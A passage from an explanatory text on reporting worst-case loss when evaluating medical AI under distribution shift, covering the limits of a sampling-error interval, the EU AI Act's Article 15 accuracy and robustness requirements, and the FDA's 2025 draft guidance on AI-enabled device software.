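The interval of 28% to 34% covers only sampling error. It does not account for uncertainty in the testing rates, a wrong causal graph, or limits that are too narrow. Readers can easily mistake it for the range of error rates they should expect at a new hospital. Thams and colleagues warn that a low worst-case loss can create false confidence when the real change is one the evaluator did not consider. The list of unexamined changes therefore belongs next to the worst-case loss rather than in an appendix.

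### Official requirements

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The article doesn't specify which shifts to test or a maximum loss.

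In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published a draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends that manufacturers of medical devices report performance for relevant subgroups of patients. Manufacturers who rely on monitoring to control risks should also describe their monitoring plans when they apply to market the device. Such guidance is not binding, and the draft doesn't call for reporting a worst-case loss. A worst-case evaluation could support a manufacturer's case for robustness under either text, but would not be sufficient by itself.
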